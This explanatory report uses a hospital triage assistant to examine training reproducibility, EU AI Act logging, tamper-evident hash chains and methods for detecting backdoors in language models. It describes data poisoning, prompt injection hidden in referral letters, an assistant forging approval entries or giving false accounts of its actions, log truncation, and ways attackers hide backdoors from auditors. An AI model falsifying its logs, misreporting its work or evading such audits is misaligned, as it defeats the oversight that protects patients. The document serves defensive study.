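Both methods look for a close match or a statistical pattern, which makes cheating possible. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that both methods could miss a backdoor, since a few planted examples are enough to create one. The researchers work for Gensyn, which has a competing method, but their objection is a good one because an attacker who knows how large a difference the auditor will accept can try to stay below it.

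An auditor could repeat the training from the same data and code, then compare the hashes of the two models. Matching hashes would rule out any difference between the models, but the hashes almost never match, even when everyone is honest.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem.

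Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum into thousands of parts and add them at the same time. Different GPUs split the sum differently, so their results can differ in the last digits. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so early differences carry through the rest of the run. If the weights from two runs differ by even one bit, their hashes will be completely different.

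Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas NVIDIA's normally keep them. Random number generators vary between platforms, and changing the number of machines can change the order of the training data.

PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has settings that remove much of the variation between repeated training runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a developer who also controls the random numbers can repeat a run on the same platform with the same PyTorch release. An exact match is generally not guaranteed on a different type of GPU or with another release.

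The hospital could already use this by recording the GPU type and software version when it fine-tunes the assistant, and running the training twice to confirm that the hashes match. If it later suspects an intruder on the training machine, it can repeat the run on a clean machine of the same type. A different hash would mean that something other than the recorded letters, scripts and settings had affected the weights. Google's approach cannot detect that, because it relies on the training machine being secure. But the hospital would still have to trust the downloaded model, since it can repeat only its own part of the training.

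### Tolerating or removing the differences

An outside auditor probably won't have the same hardware as the model's maker. The auditor could accept the resulting small numerical differences as harmless, but *Hawkeye* (2026) objects that nobody has shown this to be safe against an adversary, who might hide a harmful change among the rounding errors. Alternatively, the maker could save its rounding decisions so that the auditor can repeat them, but they take up a lot of storage.

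*Hawkeye* reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's GPUs on an ordinary processor. To use it, an auditor only needs to know which GPU the model's maker used. In tests on several GPU types, it matched the GPU's results exactly, including for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The maker does not have to change its GPU code, so training need not slow down. But the method covers only matrix multiplication. To reproduce a whole training run, an auditor would also have to match everything else in it, including the order in which machines combined their results.

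Gensyn removes the differences during training. *Verde* (2025) introduced Gensyn's RepOps library, which performs common operations in a fixed order on any supported hardware. Donaghy and colleagues then used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They released the training data, the code, a checkpoint from every hundredth step, and software that lets outsiders replay any step on supported machines, including ordinary PCs and Macs.

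They also measured how much slower this made training. The table gives the speeds in tokens (short pieces of text) per second, first on 8 GPUs and then on the 48 they used for the real run.

| Training software | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit numbers | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit numbers | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit numbers, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

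Donaghy and colleagues estimate that RepOps takes about five times as long as PyTorch, which corresponds to the third row. But the real run also computed a hash at every step and was almost seven times slower than PyTorch. It took 27.8 days, while PyTorch at the measured speed would have processed the same text in about four. They expect that moving the hashing onto the GPUs will remove most of the time it adds. Using 8-bit numbers made RepOps faster, but the model predicted text somewhat less well than a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data.

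Checking the run also takes a lot of computing. Each step processed about 4.7 million tokens. At the speeds in the table, one of these GPUs would need about a quarter of an hour to repeat a step and roughly two and a half years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. Together they will have to cover nearly all of the roughly 85,000 steps, because if undisclosed documents entered at just one, volunteers who replayed a random 1% would have a 99% chance of missing them.

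If every step matches, the maker used only the declared data and code. The declared data could still contain poisoned documents, although anyone can search for them. Auditors must also rely on RepOps for the arithmetic, and Gensyn describes the library as proprietary.

A slowdown of five to seven times would make the largest models far more expensive to train, and few makers would publish all their data. Fine-tuning is a more realistic use. The hospital's run might last a few hours, so even a sevenfold slowdown would add only about a day.

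### What the NSA and its allies recommend

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency and its partners published in May, recommends tracking where data came from and storing it securely, in addition to using the digital signatures mentioned earlier. The first of its ten actions is to use authoritative sources as far as possible and keep a signed database of the data's provenance, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025). For the hospital, that would mean an entry for every batch of letters, naming the surgery that sent it and the person who added it.

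In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued a broader guide to AI supply chains with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and updated it in March 2026. The agencies advise organisations to require a bill of materials for AI, keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved, and test new outside data on an isolated system before moving it into the main store. They also recommend file formats that cannot contain executable code, because some model files run hidden programs when opened.

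The guide acknowledges that hashes and signatures miss any change made before publication, but its advice on reproducible builds is less careful. It suggests that developers release a model's components and build instructions so that users can make the model themselves and verify it with a checksum, another kind of file fingerprint. This works for much ordinary software, but a user who trains a model on a different GPU would probably get a different checksum and might conclude that somebody had tampered with the model. The advice makes sense only if the maker trained the model with something like RepOps, or if the user has matching hardware and software.

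### How many public models come with these records

Signing has been rare on public software sites. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 finding that about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main site for Python software, listed a signature. It also cites a 2023 study that found a low signing rate on Hugging Face, which hosts millions of public models. These studies predate the first stable release of OpenSSF's model-signing library in 2025, so they do not show whether it has affected signing rates. NVIDIA, which helped develop the library, says it signs each model version.

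The best evidence on bills of materials concerns the information that publishers make available. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than a hundred downloads, from whatever their publishers had posted. The study therefore does not measure how many publishers supply a bill themselves.

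The bills scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none reached 69. These scores are inflated by 20 points for basic fields, such as a serial number, that were complete in every bill. About 73% of the bills included a licence, but only 39% named a dataset. If a popular public dataset were found to be poisoned, the hospital could not tell from the other 61% whether the models had used it.

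## What an AI system must log and how tampering with logs is exposed

The hospital needs a log, a record that its machines write as events happen, to find out later what the triage assistant read and did. The provenance record covers the assistant only up to the day it goes into service, so it would not include a letter that arrives afterward with an instruction hidden in white type. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has good reason to edit the log, so the hospital also needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed it.

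### What the EU AI Act requires

Suppose the hospital is in Ireland, where the EU AI Act applies. Many of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. The assistant could qualify as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as the triage of emergency patients, or under Annex I, which lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. The medical-device route looks more likely because the assistant handles outpatient referrals, but *Agentic process evidence* notes that each organisation has to decide for itself. The hospital must also decide whether it is the provider, which develops the system, the deployer, which uses it, or both. It is probably both, since it fine-tuned the model and runs it.

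According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor it in use. To help identify modifications, the logs would probably need to show when the system's weights changed.

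The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that for other systems the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the design open. Two hospitals could therefore keep very different logs and both believe they comply.

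Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out this duty for deployers, and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives the same minimum for providers under Article 19. Six months is short for a hospital, where a mistake can take longer than that to discover. For example, a patient with a suspected tumour who was wrongly given a routine appointment four months away might wait several more months for a diagnosis. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the entry that explained the mistake.

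Tampering comes under Article 15(5). As published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it calls for measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and pre-trained components, as well as inputs designed to make the model err. It does not name prompt injection, but it requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs. Operating logs alone cannot meet this duty, because poisoning happens before the system is in use. The hospital could use them to identify the patients the assistant had misjudged, but it would need its provenance records to find the training letters responsible.

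None of these duties applies yet. Annex III systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. A system in service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a public hospital counts as a public authority, an assistant it installs today could run for more than three years before the Act requires a log.

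### Standards for logging

Providers that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will settle much of what the Act leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical side of logging, while the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the Act.

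In June 2026 Smith stressed that neither standard was final. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), national bodies had voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. It had just reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, also lists the European version as a final draft. The enquiry on prEN 18229-1 ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from Serbia's standards institute, ISS.

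*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under the draft, a system would write log entries during routine operation, during automated checks and when a person intervenes. The entries would record error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These records are better suited to investigating a malfunction than a compromise. If an assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a letter, marks the letter urgent and makes the booking, no operation has failed. An investigator would need the letter and the assistant's output, and neither is on VDE's list, though the final text of the standard may differ.

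ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already published a broader security standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It took effect as a European standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard is voluntary, but organisations that follow it "shall" log system and user actions to support incident investigations, and developers "shall" keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts.

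ETSI uses the weaker word "should" for two other tasks, keeping an audit log of changes to the system prompt and analysing the logs for signs of trouble such as data poisoning. An operator could therefore conform without looking at its logs. The hospital should treat both tasks as compulsory, because one edit to the system prompt affects every patient. ETSI's provisions also don't specifically cover protecting logs from alteration. The European draft has a clause on log protection, according to the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

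### Delegation and oversight

Suppose the hospital logs every letter, output, tool call and model version, and one entry reads "urgency: routine; confirmed by nurse". An investigator still cannot tell whether the nurse read the letter or confirmed forty cases in a minute because the assistant was nearly always right.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that logs of system events are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures, it contends, come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, and a log of inputs and outputs misses them. It proposes a minimum record with six kinds of information:

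- transfers of authority between people and the system
- the role the system officially has, compared with the role it plays in practice
- the points at which a person exercised oversight
- attempts to repair a misunderstanding
- signs that the person and the system were working from the same facts
- who owned the final decision

For the hospital, the most useful comparison may be between the assistant's role in policy and its role in practice. The policy might say that the assistant only suggests an urgency. If the log shows that nurses have not changed a suggestion for two months, the assistant is in effect making the decision, so an attacker who controls its suggestions can reorder the queue.

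The paper applies its record to an invented hiring process and to Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot. These examples show what the extra fields would contain, but not whether they would help investigators find causes faster or more often. Testing that would require a comparison on real incidents.

The legal part of the argument is also contestable, since Article 12 names none of the six. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) takes a more cautious position that fits the Article's text better. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that the same log can fail to show that effective human oversight, a separate duty under Article 14, was possible. A hospital could therefore comply with the logging rule and still be unable to defend its decisions.

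*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that traces calls to language models. Developers could then trace what had happened in their software, but the records identified only the customer organisation, not the person who had checked a result. Fixing this would have meant changing how users logged in, and might have conflicted with their privacy. A hospital would have the same gap if nurses shared one login on a ward computer. Even individual logins show only whose account was used, and an intruder may have stolen the password.

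### Turning "auditable" into a testable requirement

If a contract says only that the assistant "must be auditable", the supplier can say that it is, and nobody can prove otherwise until something goes wrong. Two requirements from OWASP's security standard for AI, both of which *Agentic process evidence* reproduces, show why specific wording helps. One requires logs with "session context and AI-specific telemetry", a phrase that could cover almost any data. The other requires the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome of the decision, so a tester can open an entry and check for all four.

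*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the AI Act, lists five ways logging can fall short. The log may omit required events or lack required fields. The organisation may delete it too soon, or rely on manual or sampled recording. The entries may also have no link to the system version that produced them, so nobody can reproduce the result.

These checks barely cover tampering or who will use the log. A usable requirement should therefore specify the event that produces an entry, the fields in the entry, how the hospital protects the entry's integrity, how long it keeps the entry, who may read it, and the question an investigator must be able to answer with it. For the triage assistant, such a requirement might read as follows.

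| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An entry for every letter received, rule looked up, urgency set and booking attempted, and for every decision by a person to confirm or overrule | Match a day's bookings in the booking system to the log, in both directions |
| Fields | Time; case number; hashes of the original letter, the pages retrieved and the weights in use; system prompt version; full output; tool call and reply; account used; name of any person involved | Send in letters with known contents and compare every field |
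| Integrity | The entry joins a hash chain before the booking takes effect; an outside organisation receives the latest hash every hour | Change one entry in a copy of the log and cut the end off another copy; the checker must catch both |
| Retention | Three years for the entries and for the original letters and pages | Retrieve a complete case from the oldest month |
| Reader | Two named investigators outside the team that runs the assistant; each reading leaves its own entry | Try to open and alter the log from an administrator's account |
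| Question | "What did the assistant read before this booking, which version judged it, what did it do, and who accepted the result?" | Someone who did not build the system answers this for twenty random bookings, within an hour each |

The question matters most because it shows whether the log has the right fields. If the tester cannot answer it, a field is missing or nobody can find the entry. Investigators who discover a false page in the document store will also need to find every patient whose case used it, so the log must be searchable by the page's hash as well as by patient.

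The log includes a case number because the assistant is only one of several systems involved. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it. Evidence is even harder to gather across organisations, because *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no shared mechanism for doing so. If an outside company runs the booking system, the hospital should require that company to record the same case number and hand over its entries on request.

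### Hash chains and outside anchors

Help Net Security warns that a regulator may ask the hospital, six months after an incident, to prove that nobody has modified the log. Storing a hash with each entry is not enough, because an intruder may be able to replace both the entry and its hash, as with a hash stored beside a model file. This weakness may also apply to *Traccia* (2026), a platform for AI governance records that attaches hashes of the input and output to each trace and claims that the stored evidence faithfully represents the original interaction.

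A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on all the entries before it. Call the entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The hash for entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. To add entry 5,000, the logging software takes the hash for entry 4,999, puts the new entry after it and hashes the result.

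Suppose the hospital handles 340 letters a day and each produces five log entries. After ten days the log holds 17,000 entries. If an intruder changes entry 5,000, its hash and the 12,000 after it no longer match. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can recalculate the chain and see that the log has changed.

If nobody outside kept a copy, the intruder can recalculate the 12,000 hashes on an ordinary computer in a few seconds at most. The intruder can also truncate the log by deleting the last 200 entries, which leaves a valid chain that ends early. Truncation is the obvious choice for someone who wants to remove every entry made since the break-in.

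Anchoring exposes both tricks. Every hour, the logging software sends the number of entries and the latest hash to an organisation that neither the intruder nor the hospital's staff can control. This could be another hospital, a commercial time-stamping service or a public log. If the outside record shows 17,000 entries at three o'clock and the log now holds 16,800, someone has removed at least 200. If the count matches but the hash differs, someone has altered earlier entries.

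| What somebody does to the log | Chain stored only on the hospital's machine | Chain with hourly outside anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an old entry and leaves the hashes alone | Exposed | Exposed |
| Edits an old entry and recalculates the later hashes | Hidden | Exposed |
| Deletes the last day's entries | Hidden | Exposed |
| Rewrites entries made since the last anchor | Hidden | Hidden |
| Leaves out an event or records a false one | Hidden | Hidden |

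At the hospital's volume, about seventy entries are waiting for the next anchor at the end of an average hour. Anchoring every minute would reduce that to one or two. An anchor takes up less than a hundred bytes and contains nothing about patients, so there is little reason not to anchor that often. The receiving organisation should also raise an alarm when an anchor fails to arrive, because an intruder may try to block anchors.

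With an anchor, the hospital can detect that 200 entries are missing, but it can recover them only if it kept a second copy elsewhere.

### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

A patient's lawyer may want proof that entry 5,000 is genuine. With a hash chain, the lawyer's expert would need all 12,000 later entries to recalculate the final hash, and most of them concern other patients. A Merkle tree lets the expert verify the entry without seeing the others.

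For example, if a log has eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing, reducing eight hashes to four, then two, then one, called the root. The hospital anchors the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the hospital gives the expert the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The expert hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If this produces the anchored root, the entry is genuine. The three hashes, called an inclusion proof, do not reveal the text of the other entries.

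Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash, so a log with n entries needs a proof of about log₂(n) hashes. Fourteen hashes are enough for 16,384 entries, so the hospital's 17,000 entries need up to 15, which take up 480 bytes. A log with a billion entries would need at most 30.

A similarly short proof can show that an old root covers the beginning of the current log, so an auditor who checked the log last month can confirm that nobody has changed that part since. Sigstore's public signing log works this way.

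### Who writes the log

A chain preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. If the assistant could write to its own log, a hidden instruction in a letter might make it add an entry saying that a consultant had approved the booking. The chain would include that entry, the outside organisation would anchor it, and every later check would succeed. Letting the assistant add entries but not change them would therefore not be safe enough.

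The hospital should put a recorder, a separate program on a separate machine, between the assistant and everything it uses. The recorder logs each letter, each page from the document store and each call to the booking system before passing it on. The assistant has no password for the log, and the booking system accepts the assistant's calls only through the recorder, so the assistant cannot make a booking without leaving an entry. The engineers who run the assistant should not administer the log, because an intruder who stole one of their passwords could then alter both the assistant and the log.

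The recorder may fail, or an intruder may get into it. Comparing the log with the booking system's own records can reveal this, since every booking the assistant made should have a log entry. If a booking has no entry, either the recorder missed it or someone bypassed the recorder.

This separation is harder for people who run an agent on their own computer. *Right to History* (2026) observes that Article 12 implicitly assumes a central provider. On personal hardware, the same person is provider, deployer and overseer, and controls both the agent and its log. Outside anchors would still reveal whether that person had edited old entries, but not whether the entries were true when written.

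Asking the assistant what it did cannot replace a log. A language model keeps no record of past sessions unless other software stores one, so an assistant asked on Friday to explain Tuesday's booking will produce a plausible account from whatever text it now has. Even within the same session, its explanation is new text that may not match the calculation that set the urgency. A hijacked assistant's account is even less reliable, because the instructions in white text that made it mark the patient as urgent could also make it cite the suspected-cancer rule if anyone asked.

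Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the hospital should log that text too. It may help an investigator find the odd sentence in a letter. The investigator should then check the lead against the letter and the tool calls, which the recorder captured independently.

### Privacy, cost and deletion

The log a hospital wants for investigating an AI incident also contains detailed information about thousands of patients. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents said that preserving prompts, outputs and tool records can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST may address AI logs in an update to SP 800-92, its guide to log management, but it has set no deadline.

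EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum gives hospitals a legal baseline for their deletion schedules, as datenschutz notizen notes. That minimum does not justify keeping everything for three years. The hospital would have to explain why it needs that long, and the delay between a wrong referral decision and a diagnosis is a good reason.

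Cost is a weak reason not to store the full text in this case. If the letter, the retrieved pages and the output take up 300 kilobytes per case, 340 cases a day come to about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. A company whose agents handle millions of long sessions a day faces a much larger bill. If it kept the full text of only a small random sample to save money, it would probably lose the one session that contained the attack.

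A better way to save storage is to avoid keeping the same data twice. The hospital already keeps referral letters in its patient records, so the log needs only each letter's hash and location. The patient record must then hold the original file, because the hash would not match a scan or retyped copy.

The same arrangement makes deletion possible. Removing a patient's letter from the log itself would break the chain, but if the log contains only the letter's hash, the hospital can delete the letter and the chain remains valid. Short items such as "urgent" can be guessed from their hashes, because anyone can hash the few possible values and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a random number to the item before hashing it and store that number with the item, outside the log. When the hospital deletes both, the remaining hash reveals almost nothing, although a data-protection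 authority might still treat it as personal data while it has a case number attached.

The log should never contain the assistant's passwords or keys, which can easily end up in the text of a tool call. The recorder should remove them before writing each entry. Otherwise, anyone who can read the log will be able to use the booking system.

Logs can also be deleted by accident. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, the incident responder Brandy Wityak describes asking organisations for logs and hearing three days later that they can't find them or never stored them. Her cases involve employees who used AI tools without permission, but other investigations can lose logs the same way, because many systems overwrite their oldest entries when space runs out. Firewall records of outgoing connections are often the first to disappear. They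 would show whether an altered assistant had been sending copies of letters to an unfamiliar address, so the hospital should keep them for as long as the assistant's own log.

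## Testing a model for hidden backdoors

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Even if the hospital logs everything its assistant does, it may not know whether the model it downloaded contains a backdoor, because nothing unusual will appear in the log until somebody uses the trigger. It therefore needs ways to test the model itself, before the assistant goes into service and again whenever someone suspects a compromise.

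### What 250 documents do to data filtering

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then gibberish. The models learned to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably have this effect, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on about twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the attack less effective.

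The experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models aren't necessarily harder to poison. For the largest model tested, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. If the documents in that text averaged 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Automatic filters also give less protection than their detection rates imply, because an attacker who expects a filter to remove 99% of poisoned documents can plant 25,000 so that about 250 get through.

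A data team should therefore limit how many documents any one outsider can contribute. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, so this advice applies to the hospital's own letters. A surgery that sends three letters a day would reach 250 in about four months. The hospital can use its provenance database to cap each surgery's share of the training letters.

However, producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as underrating one kind of patient, or that the number needed stays the same for models with far more than 13 billion weights.

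### Reconstructing the trigger

Some tests try to recover the trigger from the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built for this purpose. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner first has the model generate text from nearly empty prompts, which may bring out pieces of the poisoned data. It then looks for recurring fragments and adds them to ordinary prompts. If a fragment is a trigger, it should change the model's attention (how strongly the model links each word to the others) and narrow the range of likely answers. The scanner produces a list of candidate triggers, and the tester does not need to know beforehand what the backdoor does.

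The scanner reportedly found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence, by the rule used earlier for test letters. The hospital could tolerate that rate because it has only a few models to check and can investigate each alarm, but it would be too high for a public site. At that rate, if one upload in 1,000 had a backdoor, the site would investigate about 240 clean models for every backdoor it found.

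The method also fails if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. They then had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which a clean model might also have produced. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) drew 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared than in a clean model's texts. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. Both teams tested only the scanner's sampling step, on backdoors unlike those it was designed for, so their results don't contradict Microsoft's figures.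 But they suggest that the figures apply to a narrow class of backdoors.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. Their own benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and several kinds of trigger. When the trigger is present, a model may answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, label dangerous messages as safe, or take a hostile tone, either generally or about one person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

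A simple search through individual tokens worked best. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Three methods based on gradients never found it. The best known of them, GCG, starts with a string of five tokens and calculates which substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times. The search produced jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

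The look-up had two advantages that the hospital would not have. Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger among the 24,000 candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the backdoor expected it. A tester without the first advantage could try every token in the model's vocabulary. That is feasible for 128,000 single tokens, but there are more than 16 billion possible two-token phrases. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested single tokens without assuming any particular behaviour, using only three prompts per token, and a trigger word ranked near the top for only one of their six models.

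False positives are the other difficulty. In one of the benchmark's models, 97% of the random tokens made a safety classifier label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first place there meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues found a way to remove most such decoys. They calculate a number, σ, for how strongly changes in the prompt alter the influence of the model's weights on its refusal to answer. They then compare σ with and without the candidate token c:

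ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so ρ is low, whereas most jailbreak tokens leave it higher. The paper gives the cut-off for ρ as 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so the cut-off needs confirming on other models.

This test would be useful to the hospital even if there were no trigger. If half of all random tokens can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, that is enough reason not to use it.

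### Reading the activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from an input to an answer. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to do a particular thing. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe from questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, each paired with the answers yes and no. They took the average difference between the activations for the yes and no answers as a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. This measurement separated prompts that triggered a backdoor from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

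Building the probe required no examples of the backdoor in action, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it will not reveal the backdoor to a tester who does not have the trigger. Whoever builds the probe also has to guess what kind of misbehaviour to ask about, and an attacker who expects a probe can train the model to evade it.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, requires no such guess. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then runs a wide range of new prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how far the two models' activations differ, with the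 largest difference first.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each and expressed each group's score in standard deviations above the average. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about 6 and the group about obsession with a fictional series scored about 3, although neither contained the trigger. The method's main attraction is that it can point towards a trigger that isn't in the test prompts. The hospital could run thousands of old letters through both models. If letters that mention one drug or come from one surgery ranked unusually high, it would know where to look for a trigger.

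The ranking is less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related topics. For two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals but did not help identify the string. The ranking also depends on the anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the anchor for a backdoored Qwen model, the relevant groups mostly dropped out of the top ten. The researchers had also written a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, and they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion weights.

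They argue that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. In their experiment, an attacker who knew about the method added a penalty during training that kept the model's activations close to the anchor's. At one setting, the backdoor then worked 48% of the time instead of every time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that works half the time would be good enough for many attackers, since they could send a second letter.

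Another problem is that even a clean model has a highest-ranked group. The experiments measure how well the ranking points to a known backdoor, but not how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model.

### Comparing a model with its parent

The hospital has both the model it downloaded and the assistant it fine-tuned from that model, so it can compare them to see what fine-tuning changed. This could reveal a backdoor introduced by poisoned letters or an intruder on the training machine, but not one already in the download, because both models would have it.

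Petrowitsch and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The weight method subtracts the parent's weights from the child's, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates each direction into the words it makes more likely. The activation method does the same with the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. The output method records which words the child has become more likely to write. All three produce a ranked list of words, and if fine-tuning has taught the child to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

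The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six models, and then made a second version of each that an attacker might prefer, for a total of twelve cases. The best weight method ranked a telltale word in its top ten in eleven of the twelve cases. The table shows the best rank that the strongest version of each method gave to any whale-related word for one of the backdoors.

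| What the attacker did | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to hide the backdoor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Shuffled and rescaled the network's internal units | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Changed only the parts of the network the weight method ignores | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling works because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. If someone reorders the units along with their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers, but subtracting one set of weights from the other produces noise. Petrowitsch and colleagues sensibly conclude that auditors should use methods from both families. But an attacker could also combine the penalty with the shuffle, and the result should escape all three methods because shuffling doesn't change what the model computes. The hospital's one remaining clue would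 be a huge difference in every layer. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder a network, so a difference like that would be a reason to reject the file.

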